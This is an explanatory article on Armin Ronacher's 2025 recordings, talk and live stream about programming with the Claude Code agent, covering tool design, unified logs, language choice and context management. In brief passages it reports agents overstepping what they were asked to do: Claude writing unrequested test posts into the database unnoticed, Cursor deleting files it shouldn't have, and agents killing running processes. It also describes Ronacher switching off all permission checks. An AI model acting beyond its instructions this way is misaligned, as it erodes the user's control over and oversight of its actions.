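# Armin Ronacher's 2025 talk and recorded sessions on coding with AI agents

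## Background and the first recording: Claude Code repairs MiniJinja, June 2025

Armin Ronacher is a programmer best known for Flask, a Python framework for building websites, and Jinja, the template engine it uses. In June and July 2025 he published three videos about programming with Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model edits files and runs commands on the user's computer.

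According to Armin Ronacher's speaker profile from the conference organiser AI Engineer, Flask began as his April Fools' experiment, and he also worked on several other Python tools, including the documentation generator Sphinx. He spent a decade at Sentry, which makes software for reporting application errors. He left in March 2025 and later that year co-founded Earendil, a public-benefit company that develops AI software. The videos date from summer 2025, when he was working on a new project and had, by his own account, only recently changed his mind about AI tools.

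| Video | Date (2025) | Length | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code repairs MiniJinja | about 7 June | about 30 minutes | recording of the agent at work |
| *Agentic Coding* | 28 or 29 June | 37 minutes | talk |
| Building a message board | July | about an hour and a half | live stream |

A podcast index dates the talk to 28 June, and Ronacher's own list of talks dates it to 30 June. But the recording was online by 29 June, when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) linked to it in *Agentic Coding*.

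### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, and a coding agent is a program that acts on some of that text. The model receives a task and a description of the available actions, then writes an action, such as a command to run the project's tests. The program executes the command and adds the output to the preceding text, which the model uses to write the next action. This repeats until the model reports that the task is done instead of writing another action.

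Ronacher's post *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, from later that June, shows a few steps of such a loop. The agent has changed the sign-up pages of a web application. To test them, it runs the command that starts the development server, which returns an error because the services are already running. The agent concludes that it can use the existing server and runs a second command that prints the end of the server's log. It then moves on to the site's address and a test in a remote-controlled browser. The error message gives the agent the information it needs to continue, and no human steps in between the two commands.

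A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, which has to hold the instructions, files, command output and earlier steps. In the example above, the log command returned about a hundred lines when the agent needed only one address. Long output also takes time to process and costs money, because providers meter use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Ronacher therefore wants logs that are informative and short.

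By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. These checks guard against destructive mistakes, but they require somebody to be there to approve the requests. Ronacher turns them all off with an option whose name begins with "dangerously", which he has shortened to his own command, `claude-yolo`. He grants that people may call this irresponsible, and says that a programmer can manage the risk by moving the work into Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. An agent probably couldn't work by itself for half an hour with the checks on, so turning them off matters for what he means by "hands off".

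Claude Code was new at the time. It appeared in February 2025, and terminal agents from OpenAI (Codex) and Google (Gemini) followed in the next few months (Willison, 2025). In mid-2025 people used Claude Code mainly in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The web version came out only in October. Ronacher used Claude Code through the cheaper of Anthropic's two Max subscriptions, which cost $100 a month. The other cost $200 and allowed more use. The cheaper plan was enough for him because he kept his token use down and worked only with Sonnet, which was cheaper than Opus and whose output he says he preferred. He adds in a footnote that none of this is an advertisement and that Claude Code is simply the agent he was using.

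### Thirty minutes with MiniJinja

A few days before the first video, Ronacher described in *AI Changes Everything* (2025) how his work had changed over two months. He had spent most of his time in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, but now mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". He gave it instructions and came back later to review the changes. While it worked, he read a book or was sometimes at the playground with his youngest child. He compared this to leading a virtual programmer intern, and wrote that six months earlier he would not have believed he could prefer it to typing the code himself.

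Ronacher admits in the post that he took a long time to accept agents. He was used to deterministic software and valued the craft in it, so he found the messiness of what agents do hard to accept. He had been slow to warm even to letting a model use tools. Much of the rest of the post is broader and more excited. He likens AI to the steam engine, expects every country to want its own models, and wonders why so many technologists he respects are holding out.

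Ronacher is more careful about productivity than the title suggests. He says he does not really program any faster, but it feels like he has 30% more time in the day because the machine does the typing while he does something else. He offers no measurement to support that figure.

The recording let other people watch Claude Code repair MiniJinja, Ronacher's reimplementation of the Jinja template engine in Rust, a compiled language with strict rules about memory. A template engine fills in the placeholders in a text, such as the name in a greeting. MiniJinja's documentation lists among its users Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which uses it to put conversations into the format a language model requires.

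Ronacher described the video in a short social-media post, to which the Rust developer rami3l replied on 8 June. He had put the video up the day before he wrote the post, so it dates from about 7 June. He says he recorded Claude fixing two MiniJinja issues by itself. It was working in Rust, which he says Claude "sucks at", and nobody had really set up the code base for this kind of work. It took half an hour, but he writes that it succeeded and was hands off. He adds that he ordinarily would not even watch, and would review the result later.

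In his later post, Ronacher mentions that agents working in Rust sometimes fail merely because they misunderstand how to call its test command. But MiniJinja also had advantages that he does not list. Its stated goals include thorough testing and staying as close as possible to Jinja2, the Python original. An agent that changes the library can run the tests to see whether it has broken anything, and for many bugs the correct behaviour is whatever Jinja2 does. A half-finished product with no tests and no reference implementation would probably have been harder to work on in any language. This is also only one run, and Ronacher does not say how many comparable attempts had gone wrong before or since.

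It is unclear which two issues the agent fixed, because Ronacher's posts do not name them or point to the resulting changes. MiniJinja's release notes, reprinted in GitHub's automated update notice *chore(deps): update rust crate minijinja to v2* (2026), list many possible candidates. Version 2.11.0 alone corrects how the engine joins lists that begin with empty values, lets the range function accept negative numbers, fixes the handling of certain escape sequences in strings and adds a small filter called "chain". Any of these looks like half an hour's work for an agent, but the notes do not connect them to the video, and the reprint gives no release dates.

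Nobody can therefore tell from this written record whether Ronacher accepted the agent's code as it stood, rewrote it, or threw some of it away. The claim of success rests on his judgement of his own demonstration, although he wrote the library and is about as well placed to judge as anyone. The project's documentation now has a disclaimer that most of the code predates AI generation and that some recent features "have been built with support of AI", but it does not identify those features.

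### An email, and what Ronacher answered

A viewer of the video emailed Ronacher to object to the energy use and carbon emissions, and to say that Claude was too slow to be useful and that its code was bad. Ronacher shared these complaints in the same post. Instead of answering each one, he asked whether it wasn't incredibly impressive how good the tool already was, and told readers to imagine it in a year.

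This is a weak reply to the email, because a viewer who thinks the code is bad today has no reason to be persuaded by what it may look like next June. It did better as a forecast. *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that, seven months later, an agent translated the whole library into Go with about 45 minutes of Ronacher's active time.

Ronacher gave a fuller statement on 10 June in *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (Ronacher, 2025). The post links to the recording as a sample of what his agent does, but he wrote it in response to *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, a long essay by Glyph, a programmer he says he respects a lot. In the essay, Glyph explains why he was largely opting out of generative AI and complains that the pragmatic users who scold AI's critics mostly fail to engage with the substance of any serious criticism. Ronacher had been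 hearing a similar complaint about himself, that he brushed criticism aside too quickly.

Part of the exchange rests on personal experience, so neither man can settle it. Glyph's encounters with the tools had all been extremely bad and Ronacher's had been "astonishingly positive", a difference Ronacher attributes to having learned over time how to use them. Glyph thought executives had to force AI on staff who would otherwise leave it alone. Ronacher answers that at Sentry, employees bought the tools first, and the company noticed how many were doing so when the invoices piled up in their expense claims. Glyph also saw rampant cheating in education and compared AI to a forklift at the gym. Ronacher describes having a model explain hash tables to his son through questions for him to answer. He thinks cheating mostly exposes schooling that was already about passing tests. He also defends scraping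 websites for training data, because he has always thought that copyright terms are too long and that sharing knowledge is good.

The post does touch on two of the emailed complaints. On energy, Ronacher accepts that consumption will go up. He argues that the world needs more electricity anyway, for cars among other things, and that the climate problem predates AI and will stay much the same until the supply shifts to renewables. He thinks the extra demand might even help, since solar power is the cheapest source to build. His argument is about the grid as a whole. He doesn't estimate how much energy a half-hour session uses or discuss whether two bug fixes are worth it, which seems closer to the viewer's question. The extra demand would also help only if solar power met it, and he gives little reason to be sure of that beyond solar's price and the falling cost of storage.

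Ronacher does not discuss slowness on 10 June. His post of 4 June, written before the viewer complained, comes closest to an answer. If he reads a book while the agent works, a thirty-minute run takes up only the minutes he spends giving instructions and reviewing. The viewer was presumably comparing the agent with a competent programmer at a keyboard, and by that measure the objection may well be right. Which measure is fairer depends on whether the person can really do something else while the agent works, and on how long the review takes. Ronacher does not say how long he spent reviewing the MiniJinja changes.

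Ronacher says that code quality still depends on the effort he puts into guiding the tool, and that he remains in control. By then he was doing far more code review than programming. Glyph thought this left programmers with the part of the job they enjoy least. Ronacher liked it, partly for the novelty and partly because he could send code back over a trivial flaw without wondering how a colleague would feel. He sees reviewing the code afterwards as the safeguard, though his remarks don't establish whether the code in the video was any good.

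rami3l's reply to the post about the video describes a tighter arrangement. He had used a coding agent, which he does not name, on rustup, the program that installs Rust and keeps it up to date. The job was to move rustup's tests over to snapbox, a library that compares a program's output with a stored copy. This is long and repetitive work. When the team behind cargo, Rust's build tool, made the same move, it had to spread the labour over many volunteers. rami3l wrote the new interfaces himself first, converted some examples by hand, and then let the agent carry on from there. He cleaned up a good deal afterwards. He also reviewed every single change in the migration before it went in and altered what he did not like.

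One piece of what appears to be this work is public. *test(cli-exact): migrate to `.expect()` APIs* (rami3l, 2025) shows that an automated reviewer commented on 1 June, a human colleague approved the change a day later, and rami3l then merged it. He said the agent "kinda worked", mainly by saving him keystrokes. It had made mistakes, and he was sad to find that it made them no more often than he had in the examples he converted by hand.

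## The June 2025 talk: advice on tools, logs and programming languages

Ronacher recorded *Agentic Coding* about three weeks after the MiniJinja video. In it he tries to explain why sessions like that one had started to work and how programmers can make them work more often. He mostly discusses the commands the agent runs, the messages it gets back and the programming language it writes in. He had covered some of this in his written recommendations of 12 June, and he returned to parts of it in July.

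The slides are terse. The fullest written account of what Ronacher said is a summary of the video that the GitHub user fry69 (2025) generated with Google's NotebookLM. In the summary, he praises GPT-4, but the model on his slide is Sonnet 4, so the summary's smaller details may be unreliable.

### Why agents took off in May

Ronacher's slides start with the models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had trained specifically to use tools. A model that knows a lot about code can write a good function, but an agent also has to choose sensible commands for hours without losing track of the task. According to fry69, Ronacher thought no other models came close at this. Claude Code let people try it, and imitators quickly followed. Price also mattered, because Anthropic's flat-rate Max plans cost heavy users far less than paying by the token.

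Cursor, the editor Ronacher had used that spring, also had an agent, but he said it stopped sooner than Claude Code. Cursor's background agents ran in the cloud, which he found too detached because it was harder to review their work or improve their environment. Claude Code ran in a terminal, so he could use it on a remote machine or have it start a second agent. His editor became a place to review code. He didn't think the terminal was the final form for coding agents, and expected background agents to become dominant eventually. In the meantime, he advised people to subscribe by the month.

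He also trusted Claude Code more, because Cursor had sometimes deleted files it shouldn't have. This is the weakest part of the comparison, since it rests on one person's experience over a couple of months, which may have been luck.

### Tools that survive misuse

Ronacher counts anything the agent can run or observe as a tool, including shell scripts and log files. He wants tools to be fast. In the June post he says he can tolerate crashes but not hangs, presumably because a crash gives the agent an error to work with. Both fry69 and *Talk*, a summary on another viewer's site, report his warning that an agent will stop using a slow tool.

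Speed matters even more for the small throwaway programs that agents write to try something out. Ronacher contrasts a script that runs in three milliseconds with one that compiles for five seconds, takes another minute to start and connect to its databases, and then prints a hundred lines of nonsense. Sentry's application was slow in this way, and his workaround was a module that watched a folder for Python files, executed them inside the running application, and wrote the results to a log. He also advises using CLAUDE.md to specify where such scripts belong and how to run them, and checking early in a project that the agent can create one.

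Tools also have to handle an agent using them wrongly. Ronacher himself added the "services already running" error in the earlier example. Without it, an agent that did not know the server was up would start a second copy on the same port.

His example of a bad tool is Rust's test runner. Suppose an agent has changed how a library reads dates and needs to run only the relevant test. It runs `cargo test parse_date`, but the test is named `date_parsing`. The runner uses the argument as a filter, finds no match and reports "ok" with zero tests passed. A programmer would probably notice the zero, but an agent that relies on the "ok" will continue with untested code. If a fault surfaces several steps later, the agent may look for the cause in the wrong place. A Rust programmer could prevent this with a Makefile command that fails when no tests run.

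### Command-line programs instead of MCP

MCP is a standard way to give an agent extra tools, and Ronacher advises against it for coding. He published his reasons on 3 July in the post *Tools* (Ronacher, 2025). One is that the tool descriptions take up space in the context before the agent has done anything, and every call adds more.

The other reason is that MCP calls do not combine well. Suppose an agent has to find which five of two hundred GitHub issues mention a particular error. With GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, it can write one line of script that fetches the list, filters it and prints the five. With separate MCP calls, the whole list normally goes into the context and the model has to read through it. Ronacher invites readers to try a GitHub task both ways and says `gh` will almost certainly work better, though he gives no token counts.

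His longest example is the conversion of his blog from the text format reStructuredText to Markdown. He had put it off because he feared that a model rewriting hundreds of posts would change some of the wording without his noticing. So he had the model write a converter. A second script compared the old and new web pages, ignoring acceptable differences, and a third analysed the remaining differences so that the agent could improve the converter. He started with ten posts, extended the run to all of them once the differences were small, and came back after about half an hour to an acceptable result. He could review the method and spot-check the output, and 150 posts took little more effort than 15.

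This is a good argument for having a model write a program when the same job recurs many times. It applies less directly against MCP, because the alternative he feared was a model retyping the posts, with no MCP server involved. But MCP, as people used it then, also put the model between every two steps. Ronacher says he would gladly call MCP tools from a script, but that their makers did not design them for it. He partly returned to MCP in August, when *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* (Ronacher, 2025) proposed an MCP server with a single tool that accepts Python code. By then he had also seen agents have trouble with command-line programs, which differ between platforms and sometimes need a session that stays open. In one test, an agent renamed its terminal session halfway through and then lost track of it.

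Some readers objected that MCP might suit non-programmers, such as someone automating a task at a financial company. Ronacher answers that generated code is better there too, because a person can check a formula once and then rely on it. But the non-programmer in this example can't read the formula. Ronacher partly concedes this at the end of the post, where he imagines a model explaining the script in plain language.

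The one MCP server he still used in June was for Playwright, software that controls a web browser. On an unfamiliar page, the model needs the result of each click before it can choose the next one, so it is hard to automate the steps without the model. On a site he is building himself, the pages are already familiar to the agent, and he has it write a Playwright script that goes through all the steps in one run. By December, he had replaced the server with a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent opens when it needs them (*Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*, Ronacher, 2025). He had also dropped Sentry's MCP server, which used about 8,000 tokens as soon as it loaded.

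### One log for everything

In a web application, page errors appear only in the browser's console, the server prints to a terminal, and database queries may not appear anywhere. An agent that sees only the server's output can't tell why a button does nothing.

The slides describe a unified log for the browser, server and database. The programmer changes the browser's `console.log` function so that it also sends each message to the server, which writes it to the same file as its own output. The SQL queries go there too. A Makefile command, `make tail-logs`, then prints the last lines of the file, 50 in the slide's example and 20 in Ronacher's advice on saving context. Because the messages are in order, the agent can follow a click from the page to the server and then to the database. fry69 adds that Ronacher keeps the SQL short by default and gives the agent a way to get the full version.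 Willison singled out combined logs as one of the talk's really good ideas.

The June post has the best example. Ronacher's application emails people a link when they register or sign in, which would normally stop an agent because it has no inbox. In debug mode, the application also prints the email to its output, which goes to the log. An agent testing the sign-in page can then fill in the form in a remote-controlled browser, find the link in the log and open it without human help. This requires only a print statement and a sentence in CLAUDE.md that points the agent to the log for emails.

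Ronacher had also tried more elaborate systems, including OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing requests through software. In *Agentic Coding with Claude Code*, a machine-generated transcript of his July live stream, he says that it produced too much output and that Claude did not fully understand it. He would have liked someone to show him how to make it work.

A log is less useful if the agent reads it too early. Suppose a web request puts a job in a queue and a separate process handles it a few seconds later. The agent sends the request, checks the database, finds nothing and starts repairing code that was fine. It could wait for a fixed time, but it would have to guess how long. Ronacher's solution is to mark the relevant point in the code with a call such as `reached(point="event-preprocessing-done")`. The agent then runs `make await` with the same name, and the command returns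 only when the program reaches that point or a time limit expires. According to the slides, Claude will readily add such markers if told that it can. The slides also recommend writing down which processes must be running and the order in which they start. Ronacher still thought agents were poor at understanding several processes at once, and according to fry69, he wished for something closer to a debugger that advances all of them in step.

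### The case for Go

In the talk, Ronacher recommends "simple languages" and names Go, PHP and basic Python. He is more definite in the June post, where he says anyone who can choose should write new server software in Go. He doesn't much like Go, but says in the July stream that he minds it less now that he writes it indirectly.

Ronacher seems to care most about Go's test caching. Go caches passing test results and reruns a test only when the code it depends on has changed, so an agent can request the whole suite every time without much delay, rather than choosing which tests to run and perhaps choosing badly. He says on the stream that an agent working in Python will test only the function it is working on and discover at the end that it broke another one five minutes earlier.

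Go code also keeps error handling local. A typical function checks for an error on the line after a call and returns if there is one, so an agent can see what happens on failure without opening other files. Ronacher shows a function with three such checks and says nobody would write it that way in Python or Rust, where it would be considered ugly. This repetition is normal in Go, so an agent's repetitive code is no worse than a person's.

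Two of his other reasons also concern what an agent can see from where it is working. Interfaces in Go are structural, so a type fits an interface if it has the right methods, without a separate declaration. Go programs also tend to pass information about the current request, such as its deadline, from function to function as an explicit argument, rather than implicitly as in some other languages. An agent that needs the information somewhere new can see how to get it there.

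Go's developers take care not to break old programs, so what a model learned from code written years ago mostly still works. JavaScript libraries change much faster. In the post, Ronacher has no complaints about Tailwind, a popular system for styling web pages, but fry69 reports him saying in the talk that the differences between versions 3 and 4 confuse models.

Python had been his own first choice, but he complains that too much in it happens implicitly. For instance, the testing library pytest passes values to a function based on the names of its arguments, and agents get this wrong. They also get asynchronous code wrong. Python is also slow to start, which adds up when an agent launches dozens of small scripts. "Basic Python", with few dependencies and mostly the standard library, avoids much of this. He is also happy with how agents use Flask, since it rarely changes. The trouble with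 Rust is mainly the test command, though in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Python, Go, Rust, TypeScript and AI with Armin Ronacher* (2025), speaking about startups in general, he also complains that it compiles very slowly.

In the June post, Ronacher says only that he had compared languages on his own workload. On the podcast in October, he explains that he had an agent write a certain type of program ten times in each language and counted how often it passed. The agent did much better in Go than in Python or Rust. He did not publish the counts, the task or the model, and ten attempts per language can show a large difference but not a modest one. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the language from that of its tools. Quick, well-chosen tests might close part of the gap for a Python project, and some of his advice on tools amounts to a way of doing this.

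The amount of training data in each language does not explain this well, since models have surely seen a great deal of Python. *A Language For Agents* (Ronacher, 2026) grants that training data matters but cites Swift as a language that models know well yet struggle with, because the tools for building Apple software are so awkward. By then Ronacher also found that agents did much better with TypeScript than with Python. He still praised Go, now partly because names from other packages nearly always have the package's name in front, so a plain text search finds them.

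### Keeping the context clean

Much of this advice also helps prevent context rot, the decline in an agent's work as its context fills up with failed attempts and noise. Mistakes stay in the context even after the agent corrects them. If it deletes a function and writes another, both versions remain there, and it may later bring back the deleted one. In his slides, Ronacher warns against starting in a broken development environment, because the agent then fills its context with repairs unrelated to the task. He also warns against letting it go "spelunking" through the code. He gives it tools for finding its way, such as a command that lists the methods in a Go project, and keeps CLAUDE.md short.

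When the context is nearly full, Claude Code can replace the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Ronacher's slide reads "when you need to /compact you lost", and he would rather start again. In the July stream, he describes asking Claude to write what it has done into a file, reading the file himself, and having a new session continue from it. This summary can also leave out something important, but he knows what is in it, whereas he complained that he could not tell what compaction had kept.

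It is better not to fill the context in the first place. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which works in its own context and returns its result, so the files it reads stay out of the main agent's context. Ronacher does something similar with Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, which Claude can run like any other command. He thought it was bad at using tools, but it could take in far more text at once. His instructions to Claude include a few sample commands for asking Gemini to summarise a large folder or look for a pattern across a whole project. The slides do not include a way to check Gemini's answer, and if Gemini overlooks a file, nothing prompts Claude to read it.

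### What is only in the talk, or only in the post

The talk covers continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on a server whenever someone submits code. Some faults appear only in CI, and finding them is tedious because each attempt means another wait. Ronacher gives Claude access to `gh` and lets it work in a loop. It changes the code, opens a draft pull request, waits for the build to fail, reads the error and tries again. The June post also omits the markers for synchronising processes and the household jobs. He had Claude put an item up for sale on willhaben, an Austrian classified ads site, using a browser in which he was already signed in. He supplied the pictures, and Claude worked out the price and wrote the description. Claude also found large files to delete, helped make the slides for the talk and downloaded a video for them.

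The post also recommends plain SQL over a library that generates the queries, partly because the agent can then match the query it wrote with the one in the log. It advises putting permission checks next to the code they protect, since an agent adding a new page will almost certainly forget a check that is in another file. Ronacher would rather have an agent write a bit more code than add a dependency, and he is wary of letting it upgrade libraries just because upgrading now takes little effort. Agents leave comments explaining why they chose one approach over another, and after an upgrade those comments can keep an outdated choice in place.

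He also discusses when to refactor. An agent can build a web interface without much structure for a while, but once the styling is spread over 50 files, it can no longer redesign anything without breaking something else. The programmer needs to tell it to collect the common parts into a component library before then. Doing this too early is also a mistake, and his only guide to the right moment is the total amount the agent has to consider. He is also unsure how to run several agents at once. Each can have its own copy of the files, but they may still share a database, and he writes that he does not have "an amazing solution yet".

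## The July 2025 live stream: building a message board with Claude Code

Around 13 July 2025, about two weeks after recording the talk, Ronacher tried out much of this advice in a live stream. He shared his screen for an hour and a half while he and Claude Code built minibb, a small message board. He said it was probably his first stream in three years, and he soon turned the webcam off because the picture lagged behind the sound.

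Ronacher modelled the board mostly on phpBB, a long-established forum program, and partly on 4chan, where people post anonymously. Visitors would use tripcodes instead of accounts. A tripcode is a short code that the software computes from a poster's password, so readers can tell when the same person is writing. He used Go for the server, TypeScript for the front end, and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file.

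### Setup

Ronacher began the stream with a skeleton that he had Claude generate beforehand. He explains in *Agentic Coding with Claude Code*, the transcript of the stream, that he doesn't find that agents work particularly well from nothing. After Claude generated the skeleton, he had chosen the server's web framework himself and added a few small functions for returning errors. Claude Code had also generated CLAUDE.md with its `/init` command, and he had edited it lightly. The file contains a short description of the project, the Makefile commands and the location of the log.

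The most important of those commands is `make dev`, which starts the server and the front end. Ronacher doesn't want the agent to run it. He starts both himself in a terminal he keeps in view, and CLAUDE.md forbids the agent to stop them. He ran everything on his own machine, without Docker and with the permission checks off, so nothing enforced that rule.

He had therefore also changed the program behind `make dev`. It is a fork of shoreman, a short shell script that starts every process on a list, and he had picked it because it was easy to modify. The list contains Vite, a development server that updates the page in the browser whenever a front-end file changes, and watchexec, which recompiles and restarts the Go server whenever a Go or SQL file changes. With this setup, the agent never needs to restart anything.

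Claude may still try to start the services, for instance if a request fails because the Go server is restarting. It then gets the "services already running" error, with a note that the services reload by themselves and it doesn't need to do anything. Ronacher says that without that note, Claude will start killing processes to relaunch them. When he demonstrated the error by asking Claude to start the services, it ran the command, got the message and left the server alone.

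Ronacher had made another change to shoreman so that the log starts over each time he launches the services. When the file kept growing, the agent would sometimes begin a new task and come across unrelated messages from the day before.

Claude's first job was to get the browser's messages into the log, where they did not yet appear. Ronacher had already written a plugin for this, *vite-console-forward-plugin*, and published it on 30 June under his GitHub username (mitsuhiko, 2025). The plugin sends the messages in batches to Vite, which prints them along with its own output. Errors keep their stack traces, the lists of function calls that led to them. Claude installed the plugin but got the import line wrong, as it had before. Ronacher fixed the line by hand and wondered whether his own documentation had caused the mistake. TanStack, the project behind the router that minibb uses in the browser,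 has since included this kind of forwarding in its own Vite plugin and turned it on by default.

He also noticed that Claude worked out the project's package manager from scratch every time, so he added a line to CLAUDE.md naming npm. The line could help only in later sessions, because Claude had already read the file for this one.

### The plan and the first endpoint

Ronacher had written down the features he wanted in a file, PLAN.md. He asked Claude to "ultra think" about it and look for omissions. Claude Code treated that phrase as a fixed keyword that let the model spend more tokens on reasoning. He then pasted the plan into ChatGPT and asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the same question, as he normally would. According to the reviews, the plan did not explain how administrators would prove who they were and had no way to delete anything. He settled provisionally on a very basic password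 check for administrators and left deletion for later. He ignored most of the other suggestions, including database indexes, because he expected the agent to work such things out along the way.

He intended to give Claude the plan in parts. The first task was to build a single endpoint, an address on the server that returns data to the front end. It would list all the boards, each with its most recent topic and post. Nobody could create a board yet, so Claude also had to write a migration, a script that changes the database, to add two boards called General and Water Cooler.

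This worked. Claude requested the new address itself and got a sensible response. When Ronacher opened the page, though, he found test posts that he had not asked for. He scrolled back through the terminal to see when Claude had created them, couldn't find the place, complained that he couldn't search the terminal, and moved on. The posts were harmless, even handy, on a throwaway database. But he had missed Claude writing to his database while he was watching the screen, and he would presumably miss more when he left the agent alone for half an hour.

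He read the new code much more closely. Claude had put the database queries in the same file as the code that answers web requests, and Ronacher told it to move them into separate files for boards, topics and posts. He also wanted each data type to represent one row of one table. Where Claude had used Go's standard function to return an error, he substituted his own by hand. His version also logs the error and sends the browser a uniform message. He makes such corrections early because he expects the agent to imitate existing code, which makes later endpoints more likely to look the way he likes.

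He let other flaws pass. The program built the list with one query for all the boards and then further queries for each board, a well-known cause of slowness in long lists, but he judged it good enough for a handful of boards. He also decided the listing did not need the most recent post after all, and noted that in a to-do file to deal with later.

### Pages, logs and a wrong folder

Ronacher expected the front end to go worse because, he said, it turns into a mess when an agent builds it from scratch. The first version of the page that lists the boards produced a string of errors in the browser. He told Claude to check the log, and it found and fixed the fault, though he admitted it probably could have done so without the log. He then had it remove unused code and move the type definitions out of a file that was getting too big, since large files are harder for agents to work with. He usually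 lets the agent write a lot of front-end code, then has it extract the reusable parts.

The next endpoint was to list a board's topics a page at a time. Ronacher started to dictate a request for cursor-based pagination, in which each page continues from the last item of the previous one. Halfway through, he realised that readers couldn't then jump to page seven, and asked for ordinary page numbers instead. When the code was ready, he renamed one field by hand, from "meta" to "pagination", and immediately told Claude. A viewer had asked earlier whether the model keeps the old version in its context after a manual edit. Ronacher said it does, this is "a pretty big problem", and automatic code formatters cause it too. He had no real solution beyond committing his changes and clearing the context often.

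The log was more useful on the page for a single board. Ronacher clicked on a board and got "not found". He again told Claude to check the log, and this time added his guess that the front end's build was missing a plugin for the TanStack router. He was right, and the page loaded after Claude set up the plugin. He was delighted that he had not had to work out the problem himself, then conceded that he had given Claude a hint. This is a little weaker as evidence for unified logs than his reaction suggests, since he had supplied much of the diagnosis.

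Claude had also been in the wrong folder, one without a Makefile, when it ran the command that prints the end of the log. When the command failed, Claude opened the log file directly and got the messages it needed. This bothered Ronacher because the context now showed the proper command failing and a workaround succeeding, so Claude might well use the workaround next time. He added a note to CLAUDE.md that the `make` commands work only from the project's top folder, but warned that such notes had helped him only some of the time. By the end of the month he was starting Claude with a setting that returns it to the project folder after every command.

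To see whether the pages worked with realistic content, Ronacher asked Claude to write 120 posts across 10 topics, save them to a file, and write a Python script to load them into the database. A few minutes later the board had threads about coffee and home-office equipment. He counts this among the big benefits of agents, because his own test data never looks good enough to give him a feel for the product. He did not read the script, since it had worked and, unlike the server code, was not something he wanted later work to resemble.

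Clicking on a topic failed to open its page, and Claude did not solve the problem. It began examining the router's generated list of routes, but Ronacher thought it was looking for the wrong thing. The router derives each page's address from the names and positions of files, and he suspected that the topic page was in the wrong position relative to the board page. Probably the router was treating the topic as part of the board page, which had no space to display it. He moved the files himself, briefly broke the whole site, and then got it working. He said that the router confused both him and the model. In his June recommendations he had already complained about its file names, which contain dollar signs. The command line reads a dollar sign as the start of a variable, so an agent that means to edit `$param.tsx` may edit `.tsx` instead.

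By this point, visitors could browse boards, topics and posts but couldn't write anything. Ronacher called the result "slightly better slop", using "slop" to mean careless, needlessly complicated machine-written code.

### Answers to the chat

Claude often needed several minutes for a task, so Ronacher answered viewers' questions while he waited. When one asked about compaction, he said he never uses it and would rather have Claude stop altogether than compact automatically. He uses written summaries instead, but these share a problem that Ronacher (2025) raises in *A Year Of Vibes*, a post from that December. If a summary leaves out failed attempts, the model will make the same mistakes again. This is in some tension with his annoyance at Claude remembering a failed log command, but a summary can record that an approach failed, and why, without keeping all the code and output it produced.

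He used Sonnet for all the coding and other models for planning. For larger changes, he discussed the architecture with o3 in ChatGPT, or sometimes with Gemini in Google's web interface, and pasted the outcome into Claude Code. He had stated a preference for Sonnet, but he also said he wished he could use Opus more, as he ran out of it even on the $200 plan. Sonnet on the $100 plan was enough for one agent at a time, though two or three at once could reach the limit.

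Claude Code has a separate plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes before making any. Ronacher avoided it because it kept prompting him for permissions he had otherwise turned off, so he asked for a plan in ordinary words. He had also tried Context7, an MCP server that looks up documentation for software libraries, without good results. He would rather paste in the relevant documentation himself than let a tool decide what goes into the context. He dictated most of his prompts and was trying out two speech-to-text programs, mainly to see which had the shorter delay.

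When asked what he does while he waits, Ronacher mentioned VibeTunnel, a program he had helped start with two friends. It shows running Claude sessions in a browser so that he can check on them while he gets a coffee. Otherwise he goes on Twitter. He cautioned that he usually doesn't talk the whole time or follow the agent so closely, and that he tries to do other work in parallel, so the stream is a poor guide to how often he intervenes on an ordinary day. It does let viewers watch him review, which they could not do with the MiniJinja changes. In December he wrote that he still treated the work as regular software engineering and reviewed a lot.

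### The failed test setup

Ronacher wanted to finish with tests, which he thought would be more interesting to watch than more pages. He had also promised to show how well agents work with Go's cached tests. He warned viewers that agents are not very good at writing tests. He needed something to test, so he had Claude add functions that create a post, or a topic with its first post, and then committed them.

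Ronacher wanted every database test to end in a rollback. A transaction groups changes so that the database makes either all of them permanent or none, and the program can undo them, or roll them back, until it commits them. A test can open a transaction, insert data, check the result and roll back, which leaves the database clean for the next test.

The existing code did not allow this. Its functions expected a database connection, and in Go an open transaction has a different type, so a test could not pass one to them. The function for creating a topic also opened a transaction of its own. Inside a test that would be a transaction within a transaction, and for that SQLite needs savepoints. These are named markers that can sit inside one another. According to SQLite's documentation, rolling back to a savepoint restores the database to its state just after that marker, without cancelling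 the transaction around it. A test that creates a topic would then run roughly like this:

```
BEGIN                  the test starts
  insert a board
  SAVEPOINT topic      the function for creating a topic starts
    insert the topic
    insert its first post
  RELEASE topic        the function finishes
  check the result
ROLLBACK               the test ends; all three rows disappear
```

The same function has to open a real transaction when a web request calls it but set a savepoint when a test does. Django, a Python web framework, handles this automatically. Programmers mark blocks of code as "atomic", and according to Django's *Database transactions*, the framework opens a transaction for the outermost block and creates a savepoint for each block inside it. Ronacher wanted the same pattern in Go.

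In his dictated request, Ronacher told Claude that the current transactions did not suit the way he wanted to write tests and asked it to think hard about a better architecture, without mentioning Django, savepoints or even rollbacks. He had talked about putting the details in a test plan, which may have given Claude more to go on. He suspected that the job was beyond Sonnet and considered asking Gemini, but decided to let Sonnet try.

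Claude proposed an interface called Querier, a common type for both connections and transactions. A test could then supply its own transaction, but a function that opened one would still have no way to detect whether it was already running inside another. Ronacher asked whether the design handled nested transactions and savepoints. Claude replied that the design had fundamental flaws, and added savepoints and a counter for nesting depth.

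Ronacher thought this might work until he read the test code. Claude had written a special function to set up the database for tests, when it should have run the same migrations as the server, and it had added a transaction manager that he thought should be removed. He said Claude had become fixated on one narrow problem and was making mistakes it would not make with a smaller context, although the context was not very full. He no longer expected good code from the session.

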